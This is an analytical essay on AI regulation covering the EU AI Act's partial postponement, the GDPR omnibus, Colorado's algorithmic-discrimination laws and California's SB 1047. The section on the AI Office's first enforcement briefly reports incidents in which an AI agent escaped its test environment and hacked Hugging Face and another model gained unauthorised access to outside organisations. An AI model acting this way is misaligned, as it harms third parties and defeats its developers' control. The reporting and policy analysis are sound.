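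EU member governments agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026. *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White) reports that they kept the current definition of personal data but supported making AI training easier. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) adds that they want fewer cookie banners, but want to limit the reduction. The governments and the European Parliament must still agree on a final text.

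The position drew criticism from both sides. In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv complains that governments are retreating from simplification. The privacy group noyb, by contrast, calls the AI provisions "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026). *Digitaler Omnibus*, a collection of articles from the German news site netzpolitik.org, describes a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data rights. The Commission had not fully assessed the proposal's effects, so it risked repeating a mistake that critics saw in the original law.

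The GDPR helped create some of its own defenders. It lets non-profit groups bring complaints on people's behalf, and noyb has built its work around that right. It also requires many organisations to appoint privacy officers. These groups and officers now have a stake in keeping the law. This is self-reinforcing policy feedback, and it may be one reason the governments left the definition of personal data unchanged.

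Complaints about banners and compliance costs were years old by 2025, so they do not explain why the Commission acted then. European leaders had become more worried about falling behind in AI and about competitiveness, especially after a 2024 report by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister. The GDPR's flaws made it an obvious target, but the provision on AI training responds to a demand that hardly existed when the law was written.

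If that provision passes, a regulator would find it harder to repeat the Garante's claim that a company has no legal ground for training on personal data. Regulators had already moved in that direction with their 2024 opinion, so the practical change may be smaller than noyb fears. The Commission's proposal would not change regulators' power to halt data processing in an emergency.

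## The EU AI Act and its partial postponement

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. In July 2026, days before most of the duties for "high-risk" uses of AI were due to begin, the EU postponed them to late 2027 and 2028. It did not postpone the safety duties for developers of the most capable models, and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces them, received its powers on schedule in August 2026. The backlash against the high-risk rules therefore did little direct damage to the safety duties, although the office now has more work.

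### Uses, products and models

The act bans a few uses of AI, such as systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. It permits high-risk uses but attaches duties to them. The act lists some high-risk uses, including ones in hiring, education, credit, policing and border control. AI also counts as high-risk when it is a safety component of a product that already needs an independent safety assessment, such as a lift or a medical device. For example, a company that sells a program for ranking job applicants must check the program's training data, document how it works, make sure a person can oversee it, and show that it is accurate and secure.

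Developers of general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, have separate duties. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), they must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks to cybersecurity and fundamental rights, and the risks of harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

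The act presumes that a model belongs in this advanced group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law and can add a model that falls below it. The EU's rules on genetically modified plants had no such flexibility, which is one reason they took so long to correct.

### A late addition

The Commission proposed the act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its draft sorted AI by use, which suited programs built for one job. But a single chatbot can screen job applicants, write software and answer medical questions. Lawmakers responded to ChatGPT and similar models by adding a parallel set of rules for the models themselves, according to CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank.

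In November 2023, with negotiations almost over, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for these models. In a joint paper, they proposed that developers follow codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. The French and German governments worried that legal duties would stop their promising developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, from catching up with American rivals.

That December, negotiators reached a compromise that kept binding duties and fines but applied the heavier duties only to the most capable models. It left much of the detail to a code of practice, which outside experts would draft in consultation with developers. So the three governments got part of what they wanted.

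### The complaints move to the high-risk rules

In September 2024, a month after the act entered into force, Mario Draghi delivered a report on European competitiveness that the Commission had requested. He complained that the EU had about 100 laws aimed at technology and over 270 regulators active in digital networks. Collison's *Draghi on Europe* quotes a passage that gives the compute threshold as an example of excessive precaution and objects that some state-of-the-art models already exceed it. The objection is weak because legislators chose the threshold to catch such models.

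According to *Draghi's report signal a less safety-focused European Union*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the report also warned that only larger companies, often from outside the EU, could afford to comply with this sort of regulation. That is a better argument against the high-risk duties than against the threshold, because few small companies were likely to spend the tens of millions of dollars it took at the time to train a model above it.

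In a September 2025 speech, Draghi said that the first bans had caused no major complications and that codes of practice had clarified developers' responsibilities. But he wanted the EU to pause the high-risk stage "until we better understand the drawbacks" (Draghi, 2025, *Mario Draghi in Brussels*). In July, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Philips, Siemens and Mistral, had already gone further and asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on the act (Euronews, 2025).

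Most of the companies named there make machines, medical equipment or other physical products rather than large AI models. The high-risk duties gave many industries a shared complaint, as broad American regulatory laws did in the early 1970s.

### Why the high-risk rules were not ready

The high-risk duties depended on technical standards that did not exist yet. For instance, the act requires a system to be accurate enough for its purpose, but leaves European standards bodies to write detailed specifications for such requirements. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it has complied. Without one, it has to decide for itself what is accurate enough, and a regulator may later disagree.

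The standards were late, and so were many of the national authorities that would enforce the duties. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, describes both delays (Niestadt, 2026). Governments had until 2 August 2025 to set up their authorities, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had told the Commission who their national contact would be, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026).

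The act made these delays worse by setting a fixed start date. The duties for listed uses would begin on 2 August 2026 whether or not the standards were ready, and only a new law could change that. The drafters had allowed the Commission to adjust the compute threshold but not the timetable.

Another fault was the act's overlap with product law. A factory robot that uses AI to stop when a person comes near had to meet the EU's machinery rules as well as the AI Act. The overlap was smaller than some manufacturers suggested, because the act covers dangers specific to AI, such as unpredictable behaviour, and lets companies combine the two sets of paperwork. But the act defined "safety component" so vaguely that manufacturers could not always tell whether their products were high-risk.

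### The amendment of July 2026

The European Commission proposed the amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025, mainly because standards and authorities were missing, which it said would raise costs and slow innovation. It estimated that the changes would save between €297 million and €433 million. It did no formal impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical and saw no real alternatives to compare.

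None of the high-risk duties had taken effect by then. The Commission had evidence about how hard it was to prepare for them but none about whether they worked, so the amendment is a limited case of policy learning. The proposal was also part of a series of packages simplifying EU law in several fields, so the Commission might have looked for cuts in the AI Act even if the standards had been on time.

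The Commission wanted the high-risk duties to begin some months after it confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, and by a final date in any case. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that members preferred fixed dates because companies could plan around them. The final law also uses fixed dates. It tells the Commission to have the supporting material ready in time, but if the standards are late again, the EU will need another law to keep the duties from starting before the standards are ready. The Commission's plan would have let industry experts, who help write the standards, delay the duties by working slowly.

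| Part of the act | Original start | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | February 2025 | Unchanged, with new bans from 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| AI Office's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Labels for chatbots and AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Mostly unchanged; four more months for existing systems to add machine-readable marks |
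| Listed high-risk uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment also changes some of the duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) exempts machinery from most of the act and requires the Commission to write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. It narrows the definition of a safety component to exclude, for example, AI that only makes a machine more efficient. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, but they must take measures to support their learning.

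Legislators rejected some of the Commission's proposals. The Commission had wanted to replace companies' duty to train staff with a duty on governments to encourage training. It had also wanted to stop requiring companies to register systems that fall in a high-risk area but that they judge to be low-risk. The final law keeps the registration requirement but shortens the form.

The new bans, also absent from the Commission's proposal, cover AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, often called "nudification" apps, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. According to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026), the first ban followed worldwide anger about images made with xAI's chatbot Grok. A general image generator falls under the ban if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such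 images with it and its provider has not taken reasonable precautions. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, both bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

Parliament and the member governments agreed to the amendment on 7 May 2026, less than six months after it was proposed, whereas the law on gene-edited plants had taken them almost three years. An approaching deadline probably explains much of the difference, since the high-risk duties would have begun if the EU had done nothing. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before that deadline.

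### The argument that the delay is harmful

Companies had to prepare for the August 2026 deadline without knowing whether it would hold. CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*, written while the proposal was under negotiation, argues that the proposal left them with more uncertainty than clarity. The fixed dates later addressed part of this complaint but did not compensate companies that had already paid to comply. Those companies may wait longer to comply next time, especially if they expect another postponement. CEWSE (2025), at the Warsaw School of Economics, reports that critics warned delay could damage the EU's credibility as a leader in safe AI.

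The postponement also delays safeguards for the people the high-risk rules were meant to protect. Someone rejected by a hiring program, for example, will wait 16 more months for them. The act also largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly, so a later start lets companies release more systems that may never have to meet the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline.

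How much protection the delay removed depends on what would have happened in August 2026 without it. *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, calls the changes "calibration, not capitulation". It points out that national authorities still had to hire and train staff, and that under the GDPR large penalties came only after long investigations. On that view, most of the lost months would have passed without serious enforcement. But careful companies often comply before anyone investigates them, and the delay removed their legal reason to do so.

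### What happened to the safety duties

The duties for general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2025, a month after the companies asked for a pause. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the 2026 amendment did not suspend or defer them.

The code of practice also stayed in place. The Commission published it in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the whole code that summer, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty. Signing is optional, but a developer that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets the act's requirements.

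The amendment removed the Commission's power to formally give the code general validity across the EU. The practical effect is probably small, because developers can still rely on the code to show compliance once the Commission has judged it adequate.

In other respects the amendment strengthened the AI Office. The office alone now oversees most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. That August the office also gained the power to evaluate a model, restrict access to it in the EU, and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

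The structure of the act helps explain why the safety duties weren't postponed. They had their own timetable and enforcer, so legislators could postpone the high-risk duties without reopening the general-purpose ones. The code of practice was ready before the safety duties began. It also helped that most of the affected developers were American, and European manufacturers had little reason to spend effort on these duties. The well-publicised AI incidents of summer 2026 can't be the reason, because Parliament and the governments had settled the amendment in May.

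The new tasks could still weaken the safety duties indirectly. The Commission estimated that its proposed changes would require 53 full-time staff at the AI Office, 15 of whom it could move from other work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. If the Commission does not hire enough people, staff who supervise chatbots on large platforms will not have time to examine the models those chatbots run on.

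### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, describes the office's approach before then as very cooperative. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the office asked some leading developers how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one, and then a fine if it still does not answer.

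Two incidents that summer gave the office a harder task. In one, an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company blog post.

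*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the Commission is investigating both companies. They had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Commission asked for more information, including the number of incidents and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

The investigation may run into a gap in the act, which exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers say this puts testing out of the act's reach. The exemption made more sense when the main danger was a faulty product reaching customers. An agent that breaks out of a test can harm outsiders before its developer has sold anything. The exemption is a more serious flaw for AI safety than any in the high-risk rules, and the backlash did not cause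 it, because it was in the act from the start.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, reports on an open letter about another weakness. In the letter, several safety groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check such claims, for example about how much computing power a company has used, and urge the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

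### Did the act use up political goodwill?

In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (December 2024) wrote that the act had "exhausted a lot of political goodwill" and was very unpopular in the European countries that mattered most for AI. Part of the problem, according to Leicht, was that safety advocates had mainly wanted the general-purpose rules, but to save those they had to defend the whole bill alongside groups whose demands industry and right-wing parties disliked. Leicht thought safety advocates had pushed for binding rules too early and expected them to find it hard to separate themselves from those allies later.

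Leicht was right that the act was politically vulnerable. The companies' letter, Draghi's speech and the Commission's proposal all came within a year of the article. But European politicians distinguished between the two sets of rules more easily than Leicht expected. Draghi praised the codes of practice in the same speech that asked for a pause in the high-risk rules, and legislators postponed the high-risk rules while giving more power to the office that enforces the other set. Michael McNamara, one of the members who steered the amendment through Parliament, said in the European Parliament's *AI Act* that the amendment preserved the act's architecture.

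But keeping existing duties is easier than passing new ones. The new bans show that the EU was still willing to restrict AI in 2026, but they dealt with a harm that was already visible and that few politicians would defend. They are weak evidence of whether legislators would place new duties on frontier developers to prevent a harm that has not happened yet. The research exemption could be a better test. If it does stop the Commission from acting on incidents like the Hugging Face hack, only a new law can close the gap, and that law would need support from some of the governments that resisted binding rules for these models in 2023.

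## Colorado's 2024 AI Act and the push to override state laws

In May 2024 Colorado became the first American state to enact a broad AI law. The law, SB 24-205, aimed to stop AI from discriminating against people in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and other important matters. The state postponed the law, never enforced it, and in May 2026 passed a narrower replacement, SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027. By then the first law had become a standard example for people who wanted the federal government to override state AI laws of every kind, including laws about catastrophic risk. They would probably have sought this preemption without Colorado, but its law was easy to attack and was the subject of their first court case.

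### What the law required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) classed an AI system as high-risk if it made "consequential decisions" or was a "substantial factor" in them. These were decisions that significantly affected whether a person got education, a job, a loan, health care, housing, insurance, legal help or an essential government service, or on what terms. The law required developers of high-risk systems and "deployers", the organisations that use them, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in how a system treats or affects people because of their race, age, disability or another protected characteristic.

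Under Colorado's 2024 AI Act, a retailer with 200 employees that used AI to rank job applicants would have had to tell them so before making a decision. It would then have had to give each rejected applicant the main reasons, explain the system's part in the decision, and offer a chance to correct wrong data and to appeal, to a person if technically feasible. The retailer would also have needed a risk management programme and a written assessment of the system's risks, renewed every year and after any major change. If it discovered discrimination, it would have had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general. The system's developer would have had to supply documents on the training data, the known limitations and the tests for discrimination.

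Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip the programme and the assessments if they met certain conditions, such as not training the system on their own data. They still had to give notices and hear appeals. Individuals could not sue under the law. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Final Fiscal Note* (2024) put the maximum civil penalty at $20,000 for each violation.

### Why critics thought it unworkable

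Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the bill "with reservations", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). R Street Institute's *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates* has the longest extracts from his signing letter. R Street, a free-market think tank, opposed the law and chose the passages that criticise it.

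Polis objected that the law regulated the results of using AI "regardless of intent", whereas most discrimination laws, in his view, deal with deliberate acts. The objection was only partly fair, because the law covered only discrimination that was already unlawful, and American law has long forbidden some unintentional discrimination, such as a hiring test that screens out one group without a good business reason.

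Polis had a stronger case when he complained of "a complex compliance regime for all developers and deployers of AI". Deployers had to write assessments even if no one had reason to suspect their systems. Reason Foundation's *Governor Polis signed Colorado's restrictive AI law but supports a federal moratorium* cites an estimate that complying with a similar Californian rule would cost each company about $20,000 in the first year. A large employer could easily afford that, but it is a significant sum for a start-up. Other states might also have added different requirements.

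The law's definitions made it hard to know who had to comply. A "substantial factor" was any AI output that assisted a decision and was "capable of altering the outcome", even if it did not alter it. The law's exemption for calculators, spreadsheets, spell-checkers and other everyday tools had no effect. It applied only when a tool was not a substantial factor in a consequential decision, and such a tool was never high-risk anyway.

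Colorado's agencies disagreed about what the law covered. In 2024 the legislature's analysts assumed that it would hardly affect existing government computer systems and set aside no money. The courts assumed that it covered any work a computer did without a person, and asked for $673,957 and 7.6 staff for the first year. Software companies then added generative AI to ordinary office products, which made it harder to tell what the law covered. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 25B-1009* (2025), which analyzes a bill that would have narrowed the law, reports that in August 2025 the state's Office of Information Technology estimated that it would need $5.4 million and 33 staff a year. The office therefore expected high costs even if the law were narrowed substantially.

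These figures are weak evidence of the law's cost. Agencies have a reason to ask for too much, and the analysts did not accept the requests. When the courts asked for seven staff in 2025, the budget committee gave them half a position. But if state agencies with their own lawyers could disagree this much about the same text, a small company had little chance of interpreting it correctly.

Part of the trouble was that legislators rushed the bill. Its official history, Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), shows that senators introduced it on 10 April and both houses had passed it by 8 May, the last day of the session. The House approved it by 41 votes to 22. About six Democrats joined most Republicans in voting against it, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. A week after Polis signed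 the bill, business groups complained in AFSA's *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024) that legislators had left most of their concerns unaddressed. AFSA represents consumer lenders, who would have had little interest in the law if it had covered only the makers of AI.

### Two failed repairs and a delay

Polis disliked the bill but signed it, partly because its duties would not begin until February 2026. He said he was confident that this would leave "ample time" for improvements (The Colorado Sun, 2024). On 13 June 2024, less than a month after the signing, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's main sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, promised in a public letter to revise it. They said they would narrow the definition of AI, shift the burden from small deployers to developers, and replace compulsory disclosure with investigations after the fact (State of Colorado,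 2024).

Agreeing on the details took almost two years. In 2025 Rodriguez proposed SB 25-318, which would have delayed most duties to January 2027. According to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25-318* (2025), the bill would also have reduced developers' disclosures and dropped deployers' duty to report discrimination. Legislators shelved the bill in May.

Polis called a special session that August. One bill would have limited the law to employment and public safety and exempted businesses with fewer than 250 employees. Another would have repealed it and left people to sue under existing discrimination law, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff (2025). Rodriguez's bill was titled "Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems", but the version that passed only moved the law's start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026 (Colorado Legislative Council Staff, *SB 25B-004*, 2025).

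Polis had been able to sign a flawed bill because its start date was far off, but the delay did not make anyone fix it. Companies that wanted to weaken the law and consumer groups that wanted to keep it could both reject a compromise as long as another postponement was possible.

### xAI's lawsuit

On 9 April 2026 xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, xAI made six claims under the US Constitution. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* explains that xAI argued the law was too vague, burdened trade between states, and denied people equal protection. The equal protection claim had some support in the law's text, which exempted AI that widened an applicant pool to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

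The free-speech claims mattered most for other AI laws. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, xAI argued that the law would force it to change what Grok says to fit Colorado's opinions about fairness. In its complaint, quoted by HR Dive, xAI accused the state of trying to put its "preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems". That seems exaggerated, because the law was about hiring, lending and similar decisions and would rarely have applied to ordinary conversations with Grok.

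xAI also argued that the required disclosures were compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. This argument could reach much further. Laws on catastrophic risk, such as California's SB 53, also require developers to publish information about their safety practices, so a broad ruling against Colorado's disclosures could have given companies a way to attack those laws too.

The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* calls this the Trump administration's first step in court to limit state regulation of AI. Weiser joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend the case's deadlines because legislators might soon change the law, and he did not defend the law at a hearing. A magistrate judge agreed to the request and protected companies from penalties for any violations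 until two weeks after a decision on xAI's request for an injunction.

### How the replacement differs

Senators introduced SB 26-189 on 1 May 2026, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. The bill passed even faster than the first law, but a state working group and several task forces had already discussed the problems at length. The original law was due to take effect in June, and the lawsuit gave the state another reason to settle.

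The new law covers automated decision-making technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a consequential decision. The table compares the two laws, using the text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

| Duty | SB 24-205 | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Developers and deployers must take reasonable care | No new duty; existing discrimination laws still apply |
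| Risk programme and yearly assessments | Required, with an exemption for some small deployers | Dropped |
| Developers' documents for deployers | Uses, data, limitations, and tests for discrimination | Uses, data, limitations and instructions |
| Notice before a decision | A statement describing the system and its purpose | A prominent public notice or link is enough |
| Explanation after a bad outcome | Main reasons, the system's part in the decision, and the data used | The system's part, within 30 days; details of the data on request |
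| Correcting wrong data | Required | Required on request |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Required within 90 days | Dropped |
| Telling people they are talking to an AI | Required unless obvious | Dropped |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only; usually 60 days to fix a violation first, until 2030 |

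The replacement removes most of what companies had to do before anyone complained, but keeps weaker versions of most of the rights people could use afterwards. Someone rejected by a hiring program can still find out that a program was involved and ask a person to review the decision. But discrimination is often visible only in the results for thousands of applicants, which no individual applicant can see. The assessments required by the old law might have revealed it, but companies no longer have to check for it.

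Some commentators regard the new law as just as ambitious as the old one. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) reports an analysis by the law firm Mintz, which thinks "materially influences" covers more than "substantial factor" did. The law's text doesn't clearly support this, because an output used to count if it could have altered the result, and now it has to affect the result and be more than a trivial factor. The new law does cover some simpler software that may have fallen outside the old definition of AI.

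The drafting is clearly better in several places. The list of exempt tools now works, although it exempts spreadsheets only if they need human analysis and contain no machine learning. Under the law's definition of a proper human review, the reviewer must have training, look at the evidence, have the power to change the decision, and not simply defer to the software. The law also divides liability for discrimination between developers and deployers according to fault, an issue that had contributed to the failure of earlier negotiations. A developer generally cannot use a contract to make its customers pay for discrimination that the developer caused.

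The state's first-year cost is also small, at $56,286, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff. The estimates for the two laws are not directly comparable, because the analysts had also expected the first law to need no extra money.

### Rules and enforcement in late 2026

The attorney general must write detailed rules on explanations, corrections and human review by 1 January 2027, the same day the companies' duties begin. Colorado has repeated part of the mistake the EU made with its high-risk rules, because the fixed start date leaves companies almost no time to study the final details.

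Weiser's office published draft rules on 11 August and scheduled a hearing for 26 October. Technology and banking groups asked for more time and said the draft might conflict with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Two and a half years after the first letter to Polis, business groups were still organised, but they were arguing about how to apply a law that almost every legislator had supported.

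SB 26-189 repeals the 2024 Act's duties only when its own main provisions take effect in January 2027, and it did not postpone the old duties again. Read literally, it left them in force from 30 June 2026, though the court order has protected companies in the meantime. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported in October that the suspension was still in place and that xAI's case continued. It also lists impact assessments among the new law's duties, but the statute does not require them.

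No court has decided whether the Colorado law violated the First Amendment. By replacing the law, Colorado may have avoided a precedent that would have hurt other states, but companies can raise the same arguments again. The next test may come from Minnesota, where xAI sued in July 2026 over a ban on AI that creates fake intimate images. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that a judge refused to block that law in September, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI has appealed.

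### The 2025 moratorium and the December order

Preemption was part of the Colorado debate from the beginning. In his signing letter, Polis asked Congress for a national law that would "limit and preempt" differing state requirements. Three weeks later, Richards (2024), of the US Chamber of Commerce, presented Colorado as a warning to other states and noted that legislatures had considered over 500 AI bills that year.

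In May 2025 House Republicans proposed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. They put it in President Trump's tax and spending bill, which the House passed by a single vote. The moratorium covered AI models as well as automated decisions, so it would have blocked laws on catastrophic risk, and its supporters would not have had to argue that those laws were bad. The office of Colorado Governor Jared Polis told the Reason Foundation that he supported overriding state law "for several years" while Congress worked out a national policy.

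On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Senators worried about losing laws that had little to do with Colorado's. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect children online and to preserve her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. Many Republican governors and attorneys general also opposed the moratorium because it took power from the states. That autumn, supporters tried and failed to attach preemption to the annual defence bill.

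President Trump then acted alone, issuing an executive order on 11 December 2025. In it, he cited Colorado's law as an example of a harmful state law, claiming it might force AI models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome laws, and agencies to consider withholding some federal money from states that had them.

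An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Trump also asked advisers to draft a bill for Congress. The bill was to exempt state laws on child safety, data centres, and state governments' own purchase and use of AI. The order allowed for further exceptions but did not list catastrophic risk as one. The exceptions applied only to the proposed bill, not to the task force's lawsuits.

Colorado's law remained an example even after the state replaced it. In July 2026 the administration published a proposal against state AI laws that it considered ideological. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that the proposal specifically mentioned Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which legislators had voted to repeal two months earlier.

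### A danger to better laws, or a useful first draft?

The executive order and the Justice Department's choice of first case are the best evidence that Colorado's law endangered better laws. A law about discrimination was a convenient target for an administration that opposes liability for unintentional discrimination in general. A state that required a few large developers to publish safety plans would have been harder to portray as forcing its views on AI. Polis's support also helped advocates of preemption, who could cite a Democratic governor's criticism of a law he had signed.

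So far the damage to other states' laws seems limited. The moratorium failed by a very wide margin after a year of complaints about Colorado, and California passed SB 53 less than three months later. Connecticut, where a bill similar to Colorado's had failed in 2024, adopted a law in June 2026 that covers hiring software, chatbots and frontier models, according to Mills. It did so only weeks after the Justice Department intervened in Colorado.

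The evidence that the 2024 act served as a useful first draft is also mixed. In Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, Senator James Coleman, one of the sponsors, credits the new law to "years of work". But the first law never took effect, so those years produced no evidence about whether its assessments reduced discrimination. Industry also wanted the largest cuts, so they are hard to distinguish from a simple victory for lobbyists.

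Other changes look more like policy learning. Businesses had no obvious reason to ask for a stricter definition of human review, and developers had reason to dislike the limit on shifting liability to their customers. The new law also kept the deployer's duty to offer a human review, although the June 2024 letter had suggested sending appeals to the attorney general. Legislators had evidently decided which parts of the first law they most wanted to keep. Whether they kept enough will depend on how many people use the new rights after January 2027.

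A better Colorado law would probably not have prevented the demand for preemption, though it would probably have changed the example in the executive order and the Justice Department's first case. Companies would still have had hundreds of other state bills to complain about, and operating in a national market gives them a lasting reason to prefer one set of rules. The administration also had objections unrelated to Colorado. A draft of Trump's order that leaked in November 2025 attacked California's SB 53 for resting on speculation about catastrophic risk. R Street wanted Congress to copy the 1990s policy of largely keeping states from regulating the internet, an idea much older than SB 24-205.

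## California's SB 1047 and the law that followed its veto

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to keep the most capable AI models from causing catastrophes. Exactly a year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report the most serious incidents. Because SB 1047 never took effect, the case shows only how people reacted to the proposal, not what it would have cost or whether its safeguards would have worked. Legislators learned from those reactions how to get a law on frontier models past the governor, but SB 53 lacks most of the duties in SB 1047 that would have let the state check on developers or stop them.

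### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered models whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million, as well as expensive modified versions of such models. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the operations threshold every year, but it could not have changed the cost threshold, which would have risen only with inflation.

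Before training a model covered by SB 1047, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would explain how the developer would test the model, what safeguards it would use, and when it would shut the model down. The developer would have had to publish the protocol, without trade secrets or other sensitive details, and show the full version to the state's attorney general on request.

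The bill would have required the developer to test, before releasing the model, whether it could cause "critical harm". Such harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The bill would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026 an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, including events that hurt nobody but clearly raised the risk of critical harm, such as the theft of a model.

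The attorney general could have sued a developer for damages as well as penalties. If a violation killed or injured someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 per cent for later violations. For a model that only just met the cost test, the maximum would have been about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The bill would also have set up a nine-member Board of Frontier Models and required companies that rent out large amounts of computing power to identify their customers.

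### The opposition and the veto

Nobel laureates, Hollywood actors and some AI developers supported the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. The bill's opponents included the large venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up investor Y Combinator, trade groups such as the Chamber of Progress, and Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford University.

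Kohler and Klaus (2024) summarise the arguments in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*. Opponents called the dangers alarmist fantasies and said the bill would weaken American companies, intrude on the federal government's responsibility for national security, and damage open models, which anyone can download and modify. Supporters replied that the bill mostly wrote into law promises that developers had already made at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

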